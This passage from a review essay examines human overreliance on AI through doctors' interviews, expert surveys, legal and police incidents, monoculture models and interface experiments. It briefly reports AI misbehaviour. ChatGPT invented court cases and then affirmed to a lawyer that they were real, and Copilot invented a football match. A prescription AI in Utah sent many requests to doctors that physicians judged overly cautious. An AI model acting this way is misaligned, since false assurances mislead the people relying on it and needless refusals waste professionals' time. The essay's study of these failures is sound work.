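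Their use closely fits the definition of unstructured delegation. They mostly used free applications on their own devices, and seven of their practices had no AI of their own. None had received structured postgraduate training in AI, and they had learned by trying things out and asking colleagues.

Several had made their own rules, though. A common one was to form an opinion before consulting the AI. Twelve compared its answers with guidelines or standard reference works, and four said they discarded an answer if they could not resolve a contradiction. This suggests that people can have a method without official rules, although the researchers relied on participants' own accounts of these habits.

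Fourteen of the 17 said that the decision remained with the doctor. "So I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded", one explained. Yet three acknowledged having been strongly influenced by an AI's output or having come close to it. All three were among the seven who warned that plausible answers invite uncritical acceptance. Only two of those seven were outside the fourteen, so at least one of the three had also said that the decision remained with the doctor.

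The two statements are compatible. A doctor who reads a suggestion, finds it convincing and writes the prescription has made the decision and is responsible for it, but she may still have given the suggestion too much weight. The physicians in the Pakistani trial also made every decision themselves, and many accepted the planted errors. "I decide" therefore describes who is accountable, and a sincere answer gives little information about how far the machine shaped the decision.

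The trainees' own accounts show how this could happen. Nine used the AI to confirm a view they had already formed, and one reported being more inclined to ask it because, unlike in a hospital, there was no senior doctor to call. Eleven felt more certain after using it, while nine warned of false security. One pointed out that a leading question tends to produce the answer the doctor already had in mind. The AI may therefore just repeat a trainee's opinion if the trainee forms one before asking, even though doing so sounds like good practice.

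Checking also depended on what they already knew. Nine relied on their own medical knowledge to filter the answers, and one remarked that it takes some knowledge to notice a mistake. That makes their worries about the future more serious. Eleven feared losing independent or critical thinking, and eight feared losing factual knowledge. One said their memory was already getting worse because they could always look things up.

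Seventeen volunteers can't show how common any of this is. Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees, and everyone who took part used AI. Each count is the number of participants who raised a theme in conversation, so those who didn't raise it may not have disagreed. Dreher and colleagues also warn that people may have said what they thought a responsible doctor should say, which would raise the count of fourteen and lower the count of three.

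### Expert ratings and invented scenarios

Doctors can describe their own work, but for harms to society over several years, researchers have asked experts for estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI. One was loss of human agency, defined as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled". A separate category covered overreliance and unsafe use.

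Overreliance ranked eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by expected severity over the next five years. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people. It covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and loss of privacy, but not the loss of skill or judgement. An expert who feared that doctors would forget how to diagnose could rate that risk only by the listed harms it might cause, such as deaths or financial loss. The two rankings also came from different groups, because all the experts chose top concerns but rated severity only for risks they said they knew about.

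In their comments, the experts disagreed about who is responsible, which matters for assigning checks. On loss of agency, one expert held users primarily responsible and thought the remedy was for them to understand AI and think critically when they delegate. Another held developers primarily responsible because they set the limits within which everyone else works. On overreliance, a third blamed the organisations that install AI systems, saying that these organisations have reasons to ignore effective safeguards.

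The probabilities deserve more caution than the comments. The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or the worldwide collapse of democracy, even if governments and companies took sensible measures. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

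In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o mini to write up to five hypothetical risk scenarios for each of 2,078 computer-based tasks. The tasks came from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and the scenarios assumed that an AI agent was involved. Of the 8,356 scenarios produced, 21.3 per cent concerned capability erosion, meaning that workers lose skills or the ability to oversee the agent. Most of these described people who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. In 97 per cent of the capability-erosion scenarios, the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one.

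La Malfa and colleagues conclude that assistance is not inherently the safe option. That may be true, but the 97 per cent figure is weak support for it, because the model is unlikely to write about a worker's skills if the scenario removes that worker from the task. Real cases are also harder to classify as assistance or replacement. Accountants who relied on depreciation software lost their skill at a part of the job that the software did entirely.

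The other percentages also depend on the instructions. The prompt asked the model to consider how people interact with agents, and La Malfa and colleagues mention overreliance in describing that part. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios at 4.03 out of 5 on average. A plausible scenario can still be rare, so the percentages of scenarios cannot be read as percentages of workplaces. Neither the Delphi study, which records what experts believe, nor the mapping, which records what a model wrote when prompted, counts actual events.

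However, La Malfa and colleagues had a good reason to choose this method. Databases of AI incidents contain only harms that someone observed, reported and made public. Skill that fades over ten years produces no single event to report, so it will hardly appear in these databases.

### Invented sources

The best-documented incidents involve references that don't exist. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The brief cited court decisions that the chatbot had made up, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it without checking the research. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, Schwartz checked them by asking ChatGPT itself whether they were real, and it answered that they were. A search of any legal database would have exposed the error. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

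In a case that reached the High Court in London in 2025, a man suing Qatar National Bank did his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without verifying it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

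Such cases have continued despite wide publicity. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief that contained invented quotations. She had used AI to draft much of the brief without checking the result. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025.

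Governments have also paid for reports that contained invented references. Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, including a book credited to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

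Neither Deloitte nor the department had looked up the references before publication. Rudge caught the error because he knew the field. The footnote would have looked normal to a reader from outside it. The German trainees similarly said they needed prior knowledge to catch mistakes.

### A match that never took place

West Midlands Police relied on false information from an AI tool in advice about public safety. In October 2025 a local safety group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham, after the police assessed the match as high risk. The police report mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never been played. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that his force had not used AI. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying the error had come from Microsoft Copilot. The home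 secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that month.

Anyone could have found in a minute that the AI had invented the match. Dutch police also disputed what the report said about disorder in Amsterdam. The chief inspector of constabulary concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. If so, the officers may have accepted the match because it suited their conclusion, and would have doubted an answer that did not. The ban might well have gone ahead without the error.

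### An approach with nobody watching the speed

Accident investigators usually give a far more detailed account of what people relied on. On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The airport's vertical guidance signal was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The aircraft's automation was not AI in the current sense.

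The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to a misunderstanding of the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected a mode that made it begin to climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the power back to idle. This left the autothrottle on but no longer controlling speed, though he believed it would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The speed fell to about 103 knots, below the target of 137. None of the three pilots in the cockpit acted on the falling speed until it was too late to climb away.

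The crew did not check the airspeed, which is a basic duty on any approach. The investigators also examined why the crew depended so heavily on automation. Asiana's policy was to use automation as fully as possible. This was a settled rule for dividing work between pilot and machine, but it left pilots with too little practice in flying by hand. The Board recommended more manual flying.

### What a case can establish

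These cases prove that such failures happen, and how they happened is useful to anyone designing a check. Schwartz's second question to ChatGPT shows that a check has to use a different source. The solicitor's reliance on his client shows that an AI's answer can reach a professional without being recognisable as AI output.

The incidents also complicate the claim that missing rules are to blame. Lawyers were already responsible for the authorities they cited, and pilots for monitoring their speed. They didn't meet these responsibilities, so another rule would help only if it made the check harder to skip or a lapse easier to catch. Some courts have punished lawyers who don't check, but cases continue, which suggests that punishment has not been enough.

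Cases can't show how often reliance goes wrong, because nobody counts the occasions when it went well. The 500 known cases would be one in 200 if lawyers had filed 100,000 documents prepared with AI, but one in 20,000 if they had filed ten million. The known cases also exclude errors that nobody found. Invented citations dominate the record partly because they are easy to prove by checking whether the case exists. If Deloitte's system had weighed real evidence badly, Rudge could have disputed the conclusion, but there would have been no scandal. The analyst who forwards a "hold" based on an old fee would leave even less trace.

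Incident reports also don't show whether people would have done better without the machine. Lawyers misquoted judgments before chatbots existed, although they seldom cited invented cases. A pilot without an autothrottle would have had to watch the airspeed, but pilots flying by hand also crash, and accidents that automation prevents produce no reports. The comparison requires the error rate of people doing the same work without the machine, which comes from controlled studies.

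Compensation claims may eventually provide something closer to a count of the harm done by AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI. A claim is an allegation, and patients often make one years after the treatment, so these first few are weak evidence of how much harm AI is doing now. But because NHS Resolution handles claims for the whole service, researchers could compare the rate of claims with and without AI if hospitals also recorded which patients they had treated with its help.

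## What happens when many people rely on the same few systems

The lawyers, consultants and police officers in the incident reports made their mistakes separately, but if forty investment firms ask the same assistant about a fund and it gets the answer wrong, they would all make the same mistake at once. Comparing notes wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all have the same answer. This can happen even when each user is better off with the assistant, so researchers will miss it if they only study individual users.

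### From a list of sources to one answer

A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages by different authors. The ranking already gives one company a good deal of influence, because few people look far down the list. But the pages stay separate, so a reader can see that two of them disagree, notice that a third belongs to a company selling the product, and look further down if the first results seem thin. As Gutoreva and colleagues point out, the reader has to compare the sources.

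A chatbot selects and weighs the material before the reader sees anything, then returns one text. Suppose seven of ten reports on the analyst's fund recommend holding it and three warn about its fees. A list displays all three warnings. A synthesised answer may discuss them, shrink them to half a sentence or leave them out, and the analyst can't tell which from the answer alone. Links to sources help, but they don't show what the system passed over.

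The developer's choices about how to select and weight information therefore affect everyone who asks. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) connects this with agenda-setting, the idea that the information people find most easily determines which issues they think about. If a few models distribute most knowledge, that influence passes to the institutions that run them, many of which are private companies.

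### Five reviewers and one system

Suppose five reviewers vote on whether an insurance claim is genuine. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

By majority vote, the five reviewers get 94.2 per cent of claims right, compared with 80 per cent for each reviewer alone, because three of them are seldom wrong about the same claim. If all five follow one system that is right 90 per cent of the time, each reviewer improves by ten points, but the group falls to 90 per cent because five copies of an answer contain no more information than one.

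The fall happens only when enough reviewers follow the system. If its errors are independent of theirs, the group's accuracy changes as follows:

| Reviewers who follow the system | Majority right |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| One | 95.7% |
| Two | 94.4% |
| Three or more | 90.0% |

If one reviewer follows the system, the group's decisions improve, because that reviewer's vote becomes slightly more accurate. If three follow it, the system decides every claim. Each reviewer is more accurate with the system than without it, so none has a personal reason to keep judging alone.

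When reviewers all copy the same answer, they never disagree, so the group also loses a warning sign. Five independent reviewers split three to two on about a quarter of claims, and the majority is right on only 80 per cent of those, so a split vote is a reason to check the claim again.

These results depend on how accurate the system is and how independent the reviewers are. A system that is right more than 94.2 per cent of the time beats the majority vote of the five independent reviewers, and good systems already exceed that on many tasks. Real reviewers also share textbooks, habits and blind spots. Suppose one claim in ten misleads all five, and each is right on 89 per cent of the others, which still gives each a score of 80 per cent overall. Their majority would then be right on 89 per cent of all claims, and they would do slightly better by all following the system.

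How much a group loses by relying on the same AI system depends on how independent its members were beforehand. *RAG Collapse* (2026) similarly argues that writers who research an article by reading Google's top results also repeat one another, but that AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce. Software that detects AI-written text would not catch a list of the best films that a person wrote using ChatGPT's choices.

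### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

Earlier warnings compared a shared algorithm to a field planted with a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when competing decision-makers share an algorithm, the quality of decisions can fall even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and neither knows how good the candidates are. Each firm can rank them with its own human evaluator or with a commercial algorithm, which is somewhat more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

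Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. A human evaluator puts the best one at the top 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
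|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it and get 6.18 each, less than the 6.21 they would get if neither did. The loss falls on whichever firm chooses later, which gets the algorithm's second choice when both use it. Its own evaluator would give it a fresh opinion on everyone who is left, so a strong candidate undervalued by the first ranking would have another chance. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7 per cent of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6 per cent when both use evaluators.

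Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, if two conditions hold, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and produces this trap. First, when independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that chooses later must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Mallows rankings always meet both conditions, but rankings with other kinds of error may not. In one standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In another example with 15 candidates, the firm that chooses later does better with its rival's algorithm than with an equally accurate ranking of its own.

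The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, firms that share the algorithm get about 4 per cent less than firms that use evaluators. In another, with three firms, the average is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with evaluators. But the two researchers also found that sharing can turn a gain into a loss when some candidates cost a firm more than they contribute.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that firms that choose advice selfishly always get at least half the greatest possible total value, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The result assumes that no candidate has negative value and that advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

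The proof starts from the candidates whom firms would hire under the best arrangement. When firms choose selfishly, firms that choose earlier hire some of these people. If those people account for at least half the total value, the firms have secured half. If they don't, more than half the value lies in people who are still available when their firm in the best arrangement chooses. Each firm could get its share of that value by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

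Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos call the result reassuring, but half is only a lower bound, so losses could still be serious. The bound also does not hold if the advice is systematically wrong, as it might be if an algorithm consistently marked down good candidates from one background.

All of this depends on firms competing for the same people. Two patients can get the same correct diagnosis without either losing anything, so the model fits hiring or lending better than personal advice. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat the harm to individual applicants as a separate matter. Every employer may turn down an applicant whom a shared algorithm misjudges, even if the employers as a group lose little.

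### Accurate advice and the supply of shared knowledge

Relying on the same system can also affect how much public knowledge exists. When a programmer solves a rare bug, she benefits mainly because her own software works again. If she posts the solution on a public site, thousands of others benefit, but she gains almost nothing more. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this gap between private and public benefit in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

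In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and specific knowledge, such as how much risk this investor can bear. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. Effort to learn produces both, but people exert it only for the specific part, because each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own results. AI gives accurate advice about the specific part and none about the general part. Because the world keeps changing, general knowledge also goes out of date. If *X* is the precision of today's general knowledge, *E* is everyone's combined effort, *λ* is how much that effort adds and *s* is how fast the world changes, then

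1 / (tomorrow's *X*) = 1 / (*X* + *λE*) + *s*

When AI advice improves, people have less reason to make an effort, so they put in less and general knowledge declines. With less general knowledge, specific knowledge is worth less, so people put in even less effort.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, and the critical value here is 4, at which a 10 per cent drop in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. The threshold comes from what happens when general knowledge is nearly gone. If it then falls to a tenth of that level, the effort needed to stop it shrinking falls to a hundredth. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls to about a tenth, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to about a thousandth and knowledge disappears.

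When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces a society's general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it, although the amount approaches zero as the AI's advice becomes extremely accurate. People's welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. When the elasticity is above 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it. More accurate AI raises the starting amount a society needs, and beyond a certain accuracy every society ends up with none.

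In this model, the advice is good, people use it sensibly and without automation bias, and each of them gains today. The loss arises because no one is rewarded for adding to the shared stock of knowledge.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls the model a serious account of a real risk, but objects that its main result depends on an elasticity the study did not measure. It also finds it increasingly hard to defend the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's part in designing new proteins. In an extension of the model where AI generates some general knowledge by itself, the collapsed state still has some.

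Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap. She argues that adding the missing older generation would change the model's results on stability. Professions have older members who teach, and they also require minimum training. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such standards, as in medicine, make effort less elastic and so make collapse less likely. Rules about who must learn what are one kind of structure, and in this model they therefore protect knowledge even if AI advice keeps improving.

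Their more surprising remedy is to make AI advice deliberately less precise, so that people still have a reason to learn. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* considers this politically and competitively infeasible in all but a few cases, and a hospital would probably not choose the vaguer of two systems. Better ways to pool what people learn raise welfare in every version of the model.

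In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a simpler version of the problem to show that copying others may leave a population no better off. Copiers avoid the effort of finding things out, so they multiply. As they do, more of them copy outdated information, until copying is no more beneficial than learning for oneself. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects this paradox with AI models that learn from other models' output.

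Some evidence suggests that the supply of public knowledge has fallen. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) report that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT handled less well. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about topics that ChatGPT covers well.

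These studies support the claim that people contribute less when a chatbot can answer their questions, but they don't show that anyone knows less. A programmer who gets her answer privately still has it, though the next person can't look it up. Newer chatbots may also work out answers that no one has posted.

### Simulations of a narrowing public view

The simulation in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) concerns the range of what people know, not the amount. Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, along with a narrowing of what they think is worth looking for.

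He represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for a draw from the middle, or do nothing. The first option resembles spending a day in an archive, and the second resembles asking an AI. Public knowledge is the curve estimated from the latest 100 draws. People earn more the closer their draw moves public knowledge to the truth, so they have a reason to look for rare ideas if they notice that these have become valuable. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, assumes that public knowledge is complete, and searches only within it.

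Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is 0.09 when AI costs as much as traditional research, 0.22 when AI is 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when it is half the price.

Peterson's result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the simulated AI never returns anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which excludes more than two-fifths of the curve. If it excludes only what lies beyond two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. The second, equally important, is that new generations arrive. Without them, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stabilises, which isn't collapse by Peterson's definition because the loss isn't progressive. People also largely prevent the damage if they learn quickly which source is more valuable.

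*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) shows how easily a modelling choice can produce such a result. In an early version, simulated users and an AI tutor kept adding to a shared knowledge base until it contained only one topic. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed a rule that limited the base to its first 100 items, and they concluded that the rule had been the main cause.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of centralisation. In the model, people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to, and an AI system collects everyone's beliefs, weights them and feeds the result back. If the system updates too quickly, it learns mostly from beliefs it has already shaped, and no way of weighting people's beliefs reliably improves on having no AI unless the designers know exactly who listens to whom. Several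 local systems, each drawing on people who know a particular topic, improve learning in every case. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

In this model, each person receives one piece of information at the start and nothing afterwards, so no outside event can correct a shared mistake. In real life, a fund's losses or a patient's failure to recover can expose one. The result therefore applies best to beliefs that experience seldom tests.

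### How alike the answers are

Peterson assumed that AI answers are narrow, and this can be tested by measurement. Some answers are strikingly alike, even between models from different companies. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

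Factual answers vary more, and have become more varied over time. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. They scored each model by the number of equally common claims that would give the same diversity, so a model with twice the score is in effect twice as diverse. They used the top 40 Google results for each topic as a baseline.

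Diversity increased between late 2022 and 2025 in every family of models except Qwen. The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the web pages scored 3,110, or 18.7 per cent more. Models were much more diverse when they could consult web pages before answering than when they worked from memory. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. On topics from five of eight countries, the answers reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and for no country did they reflect the local-language one significantly more.

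These figures are for a machine that answers 200 requests and a reader who opens 40 pages. Most people ask once or open two or three links, and nobody knows which group sees more variety. The measure also counts false claims as diversity, though they add nothing useful. Still, the results don't show a simple collapse in diversity. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of consulting the web depends on people continuing to write it.

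Using the same AI can also make different people's work more alike. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written, particularly when the writers were less creative. But those stories were more alike than the ones people wrote alone, so, as in the voting example, individual gains came with less variety overall. The experiment doesn't show what happens if writers use AI for years, or if future models learn from the stories.

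Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in science when they analysed 41 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent where AI came into use. The study covers decades of machine learning, so it is not mainly about chatbots, and the individual gains may partly reflect ambitious scientists adopting AI sooner. The narrowing probably comes less from scientists getting the same answers from AI than from their moving to the same data-rich topics, where AI works best.

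### Power over opinion

If many people get their information from a few systems, whoever controls those systems might be able to change what those people believe. Marchal and colleagues warn that companies whose systems depend on proprietary data could gain outsized influence over public discussion. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, add that users who mistake an answer for neutral information may absorb the developer's values without noticing.

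Some studies have found consistent political and cultural leanings in widely used models, and in some controlled trials language models were at least as persuasive as people at changing others' stated positions. A model's owner who wanted to promote a view would therefore have a capable tool.

The trials don't show how far the owner of an AI assistant could change the opinions of a whole population. People in a trial read an argument because researchers give it to them, and the position they state afterwards may not last. In ordinary use, the assistant would have to wait for the subject to come up or raise it uninvited, which users and journalists could notice.

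Leaving an issue out requires no argument and is harder to notice than persuasion. A system might also have more influence over questions its users have never considered, and over users who already treat it as an authority. Persuasion trials don't test agenda-setting, so most of the concern about which issues a system selects remains unresolved.

### Access, variety and competition

Comparing AI advice with a panel of independent experts or a careful reader of 40 web pages leaves out people who have neither. Despite their concerns, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can improve poor decisions and help people who can't reach or afford a professional. Marchal and colleagues describe an assistant that helps a layperson in a meeting with a lawyer or financial broker. It explains the jargon, checks the advice for conflicts of interest and suggests questions to ask. That would reduce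 the adviser's power over the client, even if millions of clients used the same assistant.

People who previously had only one source may encounter more variety when they use a chatbot. A tenant who would have asked only his brother-in-law about his lease will hear of more options, even if the chatbot's answer is a standard one. Gemini did not need to be original to help pupils in Sierra Leone learn more mathematics. The same system can therefore widen these people's views while narrowing the views of people who used to compare many sources. Its overall effect depends on the size of each group, which nobody has measured.

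Several companies compete to supply these systems, and some users consult more than one. Competition should help, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports this. How much it helps depends on whether rival systems make different mistakes. If the five reviewers each used a different system, and each system was right 90 per cent of the time with independent errors, the majority would be right on 99.1 per cent of claims. If systems with the same accuracy all failed together on one claim in twenty, the majority would be right on 94.9 per cent, barely better than the reviewers managed without AI.

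Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list other conditions that affect whether shared advice produces uniform decisions, including how far systems adapt to each user, how differently people phrase their questions, and how often people act on the answer. All of these can be measured. A hospital group or regulator could start by running the same thousand cases through every system its staff use and counting the cases that all the systems get wrong.

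## Experiments that add structure to delegation

A hospital that knows which cases its AI systems get wrong still has to decide how its doctors should use those systems. Researchers test rules for this by keeping the AI the same and changing what people must do before they accept its answer. Examples include the tutor that gave Turkish pupils hints, and the money and feedback that helped people reject a chatbot's wrong advice. Other rules change when the answer appears, what comes with it, or how often anyone checks it.

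### Questions that interrupt the user

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid acting on a first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built similar steps, called cognitive forcing functions, into software that advised 199 people on replacing an ingredient in a meal. Some people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to choose an ingredient themselves first. Overall, they followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw each suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the steps that worked best. The steps also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

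AI tools now often propose a plan for longer tasks. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans with 214 people, who judged whether AI drafts for writing tasks were ready to use. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

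The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Combining it with the what-if question seemed to bring no benefit and may have done harm. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful, so a company that relied on users' preferences would probably choose the less effective question.

Suppose the analyst's AI assistant plans to compare the fund's returns and fees with those of rival funds and then make a recommendation. If the analyst has to list the plan's assumptions, she may notice that it assumes the fees are current. A what-if question could instead lead her to imagine a different comparison and miss that the fee is out of date.

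With about 54 people in each group, small differences between the questions are uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that too much interruption can lower people's performance or their trust in the tool. The experiment doesn't show whether people still answer thoughtfully after seeing the same question hundreds of times.

### Deciding before the AI answers

The simplest rule is for the analyst to write down her own rating before she opens the assistant, which needs no new software. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The extra step took no more time, but it only reduced their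 reliance on the AI and did not make them better at telling its good advice from its bad.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American clinicians were about equally accurate whether they saw an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. The clinician and a GPT-based system assessed each case independently, and the system then wrote a comparison of the two views. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent and those who gave their own first averaged 82, a gap that could easily be chance. Those with ordinary reference sources averaged 75, and the AI alone scored 90.

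Even if deciding first doesn't improve accuracy, it leaves a record of any disagreement with the machine. Disagreement with an independent machine is a reason to look further. A person loses that signal if she reads the machine's answer before forming a view, or if she tells a chatbot her opinion and it just agrees. Everett's team avoided the second problem by having the system make its own assessment.

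Medical software increasingly displays suggestions throughout the consultation. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant built on GPT-4o with 13 family doctors in Spain, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. After adjustment, the doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6 per cent of cases with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. Consultations with the assistant took about a tenth longer. The comparison favours the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

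In the consultations where doctors had no AI help, the assistant still ran in the background. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if not. So more than two-thirds of the apparent deference to wrong advice would have happened anyway, because doctors and the AI often made the same mistake. The remaining 17 percentage points may be overreliance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

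### Systems that sometimes decline to answer

Developers can train an AI to abstain, or give no answer, when it is unsure. Suppose an AI is right 85 per cent of the time overall but only half the time on the hardest fifth of questions. If it abstains on those, 94 per cent of the answers it gives are right. A person who copies those answers, and gets 60 per cent of the hard questions right alone, will be right 87 per cent of the time overall. If she gets only 40 per cent of the hard questions right, she will be right 83 per cent of the time, less than the 85 per cent she would have reached by copying the AI's guesses too.

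When an AI withholds some of its advice, people may also treat the rest differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice. One group got advice on every decision. The other got advice on only some and knew that the AI advised selectively. The researchers picked the skipped decisions at random, and the advice was always sound.

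People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes withheld it than from one that always gave it, while people who didn't tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people tire of weighing every recommendation against their own opinion. When the AI always gave advice, these people accepted less of it as the decisions went on, and abstention slowed that decline. Beginners get no such relief, because abstention leaves them to make a hard decision without help.

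Because the advice was always sound, the experimenters could count any rise in acceptance as a gain. The experiment can't show whether confident users would also accept more wrong advice from a system that seems to give advice only when its confidence is high.

Abstention also creates work for someone else. Since early 2026 Utah has let an AI from Doctronic recommend renewals of existing prescriptions and refer doubtful requests to a doctor. It referred 28 per cent of requests in the first months, according to a summary on Human Progress, and physicians judged 31 per cent of those referrals overly cautious. So about one request in eleven went to a doctor unnecessarily, which is reasonable for a new system but would take up a lot of doctors' time across a whole health service.

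### Explanations, arguments and sources

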